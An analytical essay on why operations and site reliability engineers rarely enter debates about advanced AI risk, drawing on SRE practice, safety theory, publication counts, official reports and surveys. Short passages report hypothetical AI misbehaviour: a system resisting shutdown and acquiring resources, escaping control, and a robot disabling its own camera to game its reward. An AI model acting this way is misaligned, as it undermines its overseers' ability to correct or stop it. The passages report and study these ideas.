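# Why practitioner knowledge of deployed automation rarely enters debates about advanced AI risk

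## What operations engineers know and what the advanced AI risk debate is about

Practitioner knowledge of deployed automation is what people learn by building, running and repairing software that operates in live use without step-by-step human direction. Such software may be a script that installs a new version of a website overnight, or an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps. The practitioners are mostly software and operations engineers, who know from daily work how these systems fail, how people notice the failures, and what limits the damage.

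The debate about advanced AI risk concerns whether the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. It takes place among researchers, AI laboratories and policymakers, and on online forums. A common complaint is that engineers who run software that acts on its own do not have a large part in this debate, even though it is also about such software. Whether the complaint is right depends largely on which engineers and what kind of participation are meant.

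### The work of an operations engineer

The best-documented version of the job is site reliability engineering (SRE), which uses engineering methods to keep large software services working. It began at Google, where the "site" was google.com. In the *Preface* to Google's 2016 book on SRE, the editors complain that software engineers talk mostly about building systems, although they cite estimates that 40 to 90 percent of a system's total cost comes after launch. Most of the examples below also come from Google, so they show how one very large company describes its own methods. Smaller firms do much of the same work less formally and under other names.

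Engineers take turns being on call so that someone can be reached when a service breaks. An automatic alert can ring their phone at any hour. If a shop's payment page starts rejecting cards at three in the morning, the engineer on duty gets up, looks for what changed, and either fixes the problem or wakes somebody who can. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users see directly and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. An incident takes about six hours of work on average, including the analysis and repairs afterwards, so Google tries to limit incidents to two per twelve-hour shift.

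Much of the trouble follows a change that somebody made, so engineers have several practices for releasing changes. One is the staged rollout, or canary release, in which they give a new version to a small share of users or machines and watch it before going further. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* how YouTube's engineers once skipped this step. They were "pretty sure" that a change to the caching settings was harmless, sent it everywhere at once, and took YouTube down for 13 minutes. But a staged rollout catches only faults that appear while it is under way. According to Google's report on the June 2025 outage of its cloud services, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had released the faulty code region by region, but the part that failed never ran until a policy change triggered it two weeks later.

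Rollback means returning to the last version that worked, often before anyone understands what went wrong. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an engineer whose well-tested release knocked out a critical service. He rolled it back immediately, the outage lasted four minutes, and an audience of thousands of colleagues applauded him. Walcer and colleagues advise engineers to decide on a "Big Red Button", a simple action that undoes the change, before they make any risky change. In one near miss, an engineer had to improvise by unplugging a desktop computer before the change could spread from it.

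Other practices limit the damage when something goes wrong anyway. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the permissions that the task needs. arc42's *Least privilege* gives the example of a web server that only reads from a database and so should have no permission to write to it. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues apply the rule to staff, automated tasks and machines, since even a well-meaning engineer may cause an outage with a single typing error. They keep an emergency route around the controls, called "breakglass", but have teammates review its use.

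Engineers also divide systems into compartments to shrink the "blast radius", the area that one fault can damage. A fuse box does this for a house, so a short circuit in the kitchen leaves the bedroom lights on. Google compartmentalised App Engine, a service that runs code written by outsiders. The designers assumed that some of their defences would fail, so they put several layers of isolation around that code. Over the next five years they caught a few intruders, all of whom turned out to be security researchers, and the layers contained every one. Such layers help only if they do not all fail together. In March 2020 an undiscovered bug struck networking devices of the same model and version that Google used across its network. It caused a large regional outage, but not a total one, because important traffic could still travel over a different backbone. This is a common-cause failure, in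 which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once.

Engineers accept some failures and set a target for availability, the share of time in which a service works. For an availability *A*, the permitted downtime in a year is (1 − *A*) × 8,760 hours. That is about 8.8 hours at 99.9% and a little over five minutes at 99.999%, according to Google's *Availability Table*. Large services are nearly always working somewhere in the world, so Google counts requests instead of minutes. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them.

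Google's *Embracing Risk* calls the failures a service is allowed in a quarter its error budget. If the target is for 99.999% of requests to succeed, the budget is 0.001% of all requests, and an incident that causes 0.0002% of them to fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can keep releasing new features while some budget remains. Once it is gone, releases stop and work shifts to making the service more reliable. The target itself is a business decision. For a service with $1 million in revenue, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and Google advises against the improvement if it costs more than that.

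After a serious incident, engineers write a post-mortem, which records what happened, what it affected, how people responded, what contributed to it and what will change. If someone deleted the wrong database, engineers writing a good post-mortem would ask why the command ran without a warning and why the backup took so long to restore. They would not propose that the person be more careful. Google leaves blame out of its post-mortems because people who expect punishment hide problems, and it credits the idea to health care and avionics. New engineers sometimes re-enact an old post-mortem in a role-playing exercise called the "Wheel of Misfortune".

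### Ideas from outside software

The theory that operations engineers like to cite comes largely from other industries. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts by observing that a designer who automates a job leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice that means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs, and automation makes people worse at both. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when they have to take over. They are also likely to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual.

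Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge also asks on what basis a person is supposed to overrule a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

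Google's engineers call a mild form of this problem "operational underload". People who look after a very quiet service lose touch with it and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident, so Google sizes its teams to put every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter. Some practitioners have already applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, expects experts who only supervise agents to lose the skill that supervision requires. Reinbold, in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, predicts much the same and recommends simulation and regular manual work. Both reason by analogy, and Friedrichsen concedes that the loss of skill is not yet visible.

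*How Complex Systems Fail* is a set of eighteen short propositions that Cook, a physician, wrote with patient safety in mind. He argues that large systems always contain flaws and run "as broken systems" because backups and people compensate, and that a catastrophe takes a combination of small failures, each harmless alone. He concludes that looking for the "root cause" of an accident is a mistake, and that knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look far plainer than they were. Cook asserts these claims more than he tests them, but they resonated in web operations. A post on the blog Kitchen Soap, also titled *How Complex Systems Fail*, called the treatise required reading for the industry, while questioning whether Cook had ever imagined it applying to websites. Practice has not entirely followed Cook, since Google's definition of a post-mortem still includes the "root cause(s)".

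The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well its staff perform. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads faster than people can step in. Adding safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity.

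Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, instead studied organizations that seemed to defy this, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work at speed with few disasters. They called these high-reliability organizations and pointed to habits such as treating small errors as warnings and letting the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency, whatever their rank. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, later tested both theories against the history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's.

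Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, also distinguish "work as imagined" by managers and designers from "work as done" by the people doing the job. Google's book gives an example from Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the software for the Apollo moon missions. Her young daughter, playing with a simulator, crashed it by selecting a prelaunch program in mid-flight. Hamilton asked to add a check against this, but her superiors at NASA refused on the grounds that trained astronauts would never make that mistake. She could only add a warning to the documentation. On the next mission, Apollo 8, Jim Lovell selected the same program in flight and wiped out the navigation data. The warning helped the team on the ground to recover. The gap between plan and practice can also help a system, when people quietly depart from the plan to keep things going. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues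 more generally that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without the human variability they are meant to suppress.

### Safety engineers are a different profession

A safety engineer specializes in preventing accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power or defence. Much of the work happens before a system enters service, because waiting for the first accident is unacceptable. Safety engineers typically produce a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is a table listing how each part can fail, what the effect would be and how the failure would be detected. They also produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Operations engineers can rely more on learning from failures that have already happened. This distinction appears in Google's 2016 book, which leaves out software for nuclear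 plants, aircraft, medical equipment and other safety-critical systems.

The boundary between operations engineering and safety engineering has become less sharp. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to Google's adoption of safety engineering, with attention to major outages in which no single component fails. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* website now has material on STPA, a method safety engineers use to look for unsafe control actions. Still, the two professions have separate training, employers and literatures. Even if AI laboratories consult nuclear safety specialists, that would not be evidence that they listen to the people who run web services.

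### Reliability, safety and alignment

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety, in the engineering sense, is freedom from unacceptable harm. If a hospital program deletes every patient record older than five years each night, exactly as its specification requires, it is perfectly reliable. It is also unsafe if doctors need some of those records to treat people, and making it more reliable would not help. A lift that stops at the slightest sign of a fault is unreliable but quite safe.

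Operations engineers know the difference, even if they mostly track availability. *Embracing Risk* contrasts an address-book application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. In the second case, Google advises taking the whole service down until engineers have fixed it, since every further minute of uptime does harm. Cook adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, so inspecting a single component cannot establish it.

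Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is different from reliability, since an aligned system may attempt the right task and fail, while a misaligned one may very reliably do something nobody wanted. Alignment also doesn't guarantee safety, because the user may intend harm. Researchers disagree about what the word means. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) finds that AI safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers, who focus on present harms such as bias, ask whose values the system serves.

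### The frontier risk debate

Roytburg and Miller trace the AI safety field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued from the early 2000s on that machines far more intelligent than people could end human history. Bostrom thinks the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, so alignment work has to come first. Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gave the field much of its early support.

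The central worry is that capable systems may pursue unintended goals, and that greater competence makes this problem worse. Developers cannot write down everything they care about, so they train a system on some measurable stand-in, and the system may then become very good at the stand-in. Bostrom's illustration is a machine told to make paperclips that converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would tend to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown.

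*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into a research programme, illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking), or try a wet mop on an electrical socket to find out what happens (unsafe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory, because the conditions of use differ from those of testing (distribution shift). Its owner also cannot check every action (the problem of scalable oversight). Several of the authors worked at Google, which published its book on site reliability in the same year.

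The debate takes place in papers and reports from laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at machine-learning conferences, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and increasingly in government institutes and legislatures. Some of these places keep good records of who takes part. Roytburg and Miller were able to study twelve conferences systematically, but they left out preprints. Forum posts and private conversations inside laboratories are even harder to count.

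### What it would mean to enter the debate

Engineers could take part as authors, writing the papers, reports and forum posts that other participants read. They could also appear only as cited sources, when a researcher who has never run a service refers to a post-mortem or to Bainbridge. Cook, a physician, entered web operations this way when engineers read and recommended his work. Engineers could also act as witnesses, giving evidence to a legislature, answering a survey or advising a laboratory on a document that does not name them.

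Finally, AI developers may use ideas from operations without having worked with operations engineers. A laboratory that gives a new model to a few hundred testers before releasing it to the public is doing a staged rollout, even if nobody there learned the practice from an operations engineer. Google similarly adopted blameless post-mortems from medicine and aviation, although it acknowledged where they came from.

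These kinds of participation leave different evidence. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship because it shows direct collaboration, and they regard citations as a noisy signal of how people receive an idea. A count of authors would miss an engineer who advised a laboratory in private, and neither authorship nor citation counts would include a borrowed practice whose users never mention its origin. Operations engineers could therefore be almost absent from the author lists even if the laboratories use some of their methods every day.

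## What publication records show about who takes part

No published study appears to have counted how many operations engineers write about advanced AI risk. Several researchers have counted AI safety papers for other reasons, but none reported what authors do for a living, so their figures can't show whether practitioners are missing. They did find a divided field, but the divisions they measured are mostly among researchers.

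### Divisions among researchers

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in AI ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "algorithmic bias", which left 11,831. They then used a language model to classify these by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic was safety or ethics. In a sample of 120 classifications, the model agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with another 94% of the time.

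Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to sort papers and authors into camps. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same camp. That share would be about 50% if two camps of equal size paired up at random, and 100% if the camps never worked together. It was 83.1%. In a second network, where two papers are linked if they share an author, 71.2% of links joined papers from the same camp.

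Roytburg and Miller conclude that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their own table makes this hard to accept. The network contains 4,564 authors, each with at least two papers in the sample. Judging by keywords, 27% of them have worked only on safety, 22% only on ethics, and 51% on both.

The paper does not explain how the mixed authors entered the calculation, but the arithmetic gives a strong hint. According to Roytburg and Miller, 73.5% of the safety authors' links stay within safety, and 68.2% of the ethics authors' links stay within ethics. For every link across the divide, that implies 0.735 / 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links inside safety and 0.682 / 0.318 ≈ 2.14 inside ethics. The overall share is then

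(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

which is the published figure. The same check works for the network of papers. This would be quite a coincidence if the calculation had included a third group. Probably Roytburg and Miller either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to the nearer camp. If they dropped them, the result describes fewer than half of the people in the network. If they assigned them, many of the links "within" a camp join people who have worked in both.

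Roytburg and Miller's abstract also attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections between the camps to 5% of papers, but their results give the figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaboration between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the links unchanged, the top 5% still carried 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have worked with many others, and only a small part has to do with safety and ethics.

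The pattern is similar for distance. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. That gap is real, but such chains connect even fewer pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

There is some separation between safety and ethics, but it looks weaker than in the headline figures. The study reveals very little about operations engineers, because an engineer who spends most of the week on call and has co-written two papers on jailbreaking would count simply as a safety author.

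### How much research looks at systems in use

Researchers could be studying the live systems that operations engineers run, even if few of the engineers write papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for such work among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. One member of the research team, Tim O'Reilly, runs the company that published Google's book on site reliability engineering.

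The team first kept any paper with a word such as "safety", "risk" or "testing" in its title or abstract, which roughly halved the collection. They then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper was actually about safety or reliability, which left 795 academic and 383 corporate papers, 1,178 in total. The model assigned each paper to only one of eight categories, again from the title and abstract, and gave a written justification. The team does not report comparing these labels with human judgements.

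Corporate research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues, again using language models, estimate that only 15 to 35% of the papers on testing and evaluation deal substantively with deployed systems, for example through user studies or live monitoring. They found just four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely in their products. The companies also published little research on the safety of AI agents.

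The team found that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers on generative AI deal with high-stakes areas of deployment. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 safety papers. The team searched the full set for keywords in eight areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as hiring, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure, copyright, and behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave 67 matches among 1,527 corporate papers and 217 among 3,578 academic ones.

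The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, most of which are not about safety, so it is less damning than 4% of safety research would be. The keywords are also rather narrow. The medical ones, such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients.

The eight areas describe where AI might do harm, not how people keep it running. None of them covers outages, rollbacks or excessive permissions. Even the category for post-deployment risks is about social effects such as addiction and phishing. Strauss and colleagues give decent evidence that eleven leading institutions publish little about AI in live use. But it's unclear from this evidence whether practitioners there lack the knowledge or whether it stays inside the companies, which also control most of the data. The team excluded system cards, the documents that companies release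 with a new model to describe its tests and limitations, though lessons from live use might appear there.

A review of the older literature makes the field look closer to engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers up to 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works. After screening titles and abstracts and reading the remaining papers in full, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

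The largest group of papers concerned noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual inputs, and the second largest concerned lack of monitoring. The smallest of the eight groups concerned undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They compare research on noisy inputs to reliability engineering, and training AI agents in simulated environments to using flight simulators. They also worry that equating AI safety with existential risk may shut out practitioners who care about safety for other reasons.

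This is good evidence that the two fields share problems, but not that the same people work in both. A researcher who teaches an image classifier to cope with blurred photographs shares a goal with reliability engineers but may never have met one. The word "monitoring" can also mislead. In the review it covers research on explaining what happens inside a model, along with privacy and ethical violations, which is quite different from alerting an engineer overnight that a system has failed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves found relatively little real-world testing of AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots.

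### How the searches filter out practitioners

All three teams had sensible reasons for their search rules, but the rules tend to exclude the kind of paper a practitioner would write. Roytburg and Miller told their language model to reject papers on "traditional software engineering topics not specific to AI" and papers on protecting systems from ordinary cyberattacks. Those instructions would exclude a paper on how to roll back a faulty release, even if all of it applied to AI agents.

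Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required papers to include some form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. "Reliable" did not qualify, although site reliability engineers use a form of that word to describe their work. They also excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one particular use of AI. That rule could easily exclude a hospital's account of running its own diagnostic tool, and practitioners' knowledge often takes this form. Strauss and colleagues had no such rule, but they would miss a bank's report on its own AI agent unless someone at one of their eleven institutions co-wrote it.

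The choice of conferences matters just as much. The twelve in Roytburg and Miller's sample include none on software engineering, dependable computing or operations, such as SREcon, where site reliability engineers give talks to one another. A list of employers would not show who is a practitioner either, because a research scientist and an on-call engineer at Google have the same affiliation.

These studies cannot show that operations engineers are absent from AI safety research, because they were not designed to find such engineers and a low count would partly reflect the search rules.

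### Safety engineers in the International AI Safety Report

Official documents are a second place to look for engineers, because they often list every contributor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is probably the closest thing the debate has to an official summary of the evidence. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and 96 experts worked on it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal.

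Its passage on lessons from other fields calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant". The passage explains that interactions between the parts of a system can cause accidents even when no component fails. It recommends several methods from the field, including safety cases, layered defences, and analysis of how a fault in one component could endanger the whole system. It also describes how nuclear regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit.

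The examples in this passage come from aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical devices and defence. The only sentence on reliability engineering describes it as broader because it also deals with non-critical failures. The passage does not mention cloud services or websites. Safety engineering has entered the debate here without operations engineering.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) spreads the same kind of material across tables of risk management practices. It lists STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, next to safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment. It also lists several things that operations engineers do every day: releasing a system in stages, monitoring it continuously, restricting access by role, and reporting incidents. Its example of layered defences comes from public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each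 stop some infections. The report does not mention that people who run software have used all these practices for years.

The 2026 edition has a section on reliability, where one might expect operations engineers to feature. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is broader than the engineering definition and close to what many people mean by alignment. They note that several agents built on the same model may fail together, which an operations engineer would recognise as a common-cause failure.

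The summary only briefly addresses whether older knowledge carries over. It acknowledges earlier research on the reliability of agents in conventional software, but says the applicability of that research to modern agents is "unclear" because these often rely on large language models. It lists this as a gap in the evidence and does not argue either way. This is notable for an official summary, because its writers knew the research existed but did not feel able to rely on it.

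The contributor list gives some idea of why. Of the 33 writers, 18 give a university or academic research institute as their affiliation, 12 give a think tank or other research or policy organisation, one works at a British government research agency, and two are independent. None gives a company that runs large software services. Affiliations don't show people's professions or past work, so some of the writers may be operations engineers, but the list does not identify them as such.

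People who know safety engineering are easier to find. Shalaleh Rismani, one of the four core writers, has studied how to apply safety engineering methods to machine learning. John McDermid of the University of York, a specialist in safety-critical software, was a senior adviser to both editions. Roel Dobbe, who had responded to the 2025 edition with a paper from a system safety perspective, informally reviewed the next one. These are mainly academic specialists, so even in this group, people who carry out safety assessments in industry are hard to find.

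Eighteen companies and similar organisations, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, also reviewed the 2026 edition. The list of reviewers names only the organisations, so if Microsoft sent the section on reliability to the engineers who run its cloud, there would be no public record of it.

### Witnesses and drafting groups

Legislators choose whom to invite to a hearing, so the witness list shows whose knowledge they thought they needed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, lists the nine people who testified at the first three. Five came from companies: the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft, the chief scientist of Nvidia, and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The other four were professors, including Bengio.

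None of these witnesses had a job running software day to day, though some know a great deal about engineering, and a chief executive can pass on what the staff have learned. The study puts all five company witnesses under "tech industry", where it would also have put an on-call engineer. Anyone who looked only at the category totals would therefore conclude that industry practitioners were well represented.

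Three hearings are a tiny sample, and the Senate may well prefer senior people on any subject. A fair test would check whether working engineers appear more often at hearings on subjects such as aviation or power cuts than at hearings on AI. Much of the data already exists in *C-QUERI* (2025), which covers 16,130 congressional hearings over twenty years and 69,149 witnesses, with their affiliations. Its transcripts stop in April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so somebody would have to add the recent AI hearings. They would also need to look up job titles, because an affiliation doesn't show what job a person does, whether it appears in a witness list or a list of authors.

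Less is known about the groups that draft official rules. For example, nobody seems to have published a breakdown by profession of the people who worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues list the more than two dozen companies that had signed it by December 2025, but signing the code doesn't mean a company helped write it. A company can also do either without asking its operations staff.

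### Where operations engineers publish

Operations engineers have little reason to write conference papers on machine learning. They give talks to other engineers, publish post-mortems after outages, and write blogs and the occasional book. Friedrichsen and Reinbold, the two practitioners who applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, did so in online essays. Those essays are the kind of contribution that practitioners supposedly never make, but none of the three literature counts would include them.

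No study appears to have examined how many talks at operations conferences discuss the risks of AI agents, whether that number is growing, or whether any of the speakers have extreme risks in mind. Talks would be feasible to study, since conference programmes usually give a speaker's name and job. Post-mortems would be harder, because companies keep many of them internal and often publish the rest without naming an author.

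The other side of the debate is also poorly covered. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms for some communities, and included only the most influential preprints. They would therefore not count a forum post that uses a cloud outage to make a point about advanced AI, or a reply from the engineer who fixed the outage. One simpler first step would be to count how often papers and forum posts about catastrophic risk cite a post-mortem.

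## What surveys and interviews show about practitioners' views

Nobody appears to have surveyed operations engineers as a group about catastrophic AI risk, and author lists cannot show what engineers who never write papers think about it. Researchers have surveyed people who publish on AI, companies have polled IT staff and software developers, and a few teams have interviewed people who build or review AI products. In the one survey that compares them directly, AI safety researchers worry far more about catastrophe than other AI specialists do. There is little sign that people in industry think differently from academics.

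### Safety researchers and everyone else

During an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge, Field (2025) made that comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from the same fellowship. Of all respondents, 16.3% described themselves as an "industry engineer or researcher". Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for five of them.

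| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

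On average, the industry respondents leaned towards thinking the risks are overstated, but they also thought researchers should consider them. They somewhat doubted that people can always turn an AI off, though the safety researchers doubted it much more. They were also slightly firmer than the safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time.

These averages almost certainly come from only 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers. The percentages for each career don't fit 111 respondents, since 16.3% of 111 is 18.1 people, but they fit 86 exactly, with 14 in industry. Every industry mean is also a whole number divided by 14 (50/14 = 3.57 and 38/14 = 2.71), and every mean for safety researchers is a whole number divided by 7 (11/7 = 1.57 and 9/7 = 1.29). If one of the seven safety researchers had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen by 0.57.

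Still, the gap on whether the risks are overstated is too large to dismiss as chance. Answers to that statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 across the sample. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then roughly

1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/7) ≈ 0.55,

and the observed gap of 2.0 is more than three times as large. A 95% range for the true gap would run from about 0.9 to 3.1. This calculation treats the respondents as random samples, which they were not, especially when most of the safety researchers came through one programme.

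The gap between industry and academics on the same statement is only 0.3, well within what chance could produce. Field therefore provides evidence that safety researchers differ from other AI specialists, but not that practitioners differ from academics. It's also unclear how many of the 14 ran live systems, because the survey put engineers and researchers in industry into one category.

Field found that the answers tended to cluster into two views. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also wanted sooner arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives for self-preservation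 to emerge and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. These views are tendencies. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so many people could hold some beliefs from each view.

The two groups also knew different things. Field asked how familiar respondents were with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. About 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, and even for the alignment problem it was 33%. The safety researchers knew less about machine learning, particularly harder topics such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

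Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Only 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could have led to their familiarity with the literature. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was also weak (0.23), corresponding to about 5% of the variation in answers.

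Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents each read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The reading barely changed their opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the hope that better explanations would persuade sceptics.

None of the eight ideas in Field's survey came from operations. Field could therefore show that engineers don't know the vocabulary of AI safety, but not whether safety researchers know what a rollback or an error budget is. Safety researchers' knowledge of operations matters more to whether practitioner knowledge reaches the debate, and no survey seems to have measured it.

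### Why polls range from 3% to 49%

Larger surveys give very different impressions of how many technical people worry about extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had recently posted AI papers online an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.

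The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The figure is low partly because the team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Even if no answer fell into more than one of these four categories, together they would cover only 10.4% of answers.

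Karanam, the survey's main coder, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that respondents in industry were as likely as others to name existential risk. But 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations. If the remaining 23%, who worked in industry or government, answered the open question as often as everyone else, they gave about 855 answers. At a rate of 3.4%, about 29 of those would have named existential risk, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of about one percentage point.

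People in companies mentioned hype more often than other respondents (7% against 4%) and were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. Respondents' expectations about the technology seem to matter more than their employer. Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

The worries closest to an operations engineer's daily work were also uncommon. 4.0% of answers concerned performance, which includes false outputs and poor robustness, and 1.9% concerned a lack of human oversight.

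A poll of IT staff two years earlier had produced a far more alarming number, with 49% saying that innovations in AI could lead to human extinction, according to Nextgov's *49% of Tech Pros Believe AI Poses ‘Existential Threat’ to Humanity*. The technology marketing company Spiceworks Ziff Davis conducted the poll of more than 1,400 IT professionals in June 2022 for *2023 State of IT*, its annual report on technology budgets. People in such jobs often buy, install and maintain their employers' systems, so they are probably closer to operations engineers than people who write AI papers are. The company did not take the result very seriously, and remarked that IT professionals like films about misbehaving AI, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It reported some of its AI results only for businesses that used or planned to use AI, so the 49% may be based on fewer than 1,400 people.

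The IT staff and the AI researchers answered different questions, so the results don't show that IT staff are fourteen times as worried. Agreeing that AI could cause extinction only means thinking it possible. A person who puts the chance at one in ten thousand can agree with that and still name fake news as the biggest worry. The IT staff could also agree with as many statements as they liked, while the researchers had to come up with a single worry themselves.

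The other answers suggest that the format explains most of the difference. In the IT poll, 55% said AI would create major privacy problems, but only 4.0% of the researchers' open answers mentioned privacy. That drop is also fourteenfold, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are indifferent to privacy. For jobs the drop was sevenfold, from 51% to 7.1%. The populations and dates differ as well. Spiceworks Ziff Davis ran its poll five months before the release of ChatGPT, when many IT workers had little experience with systems like it.

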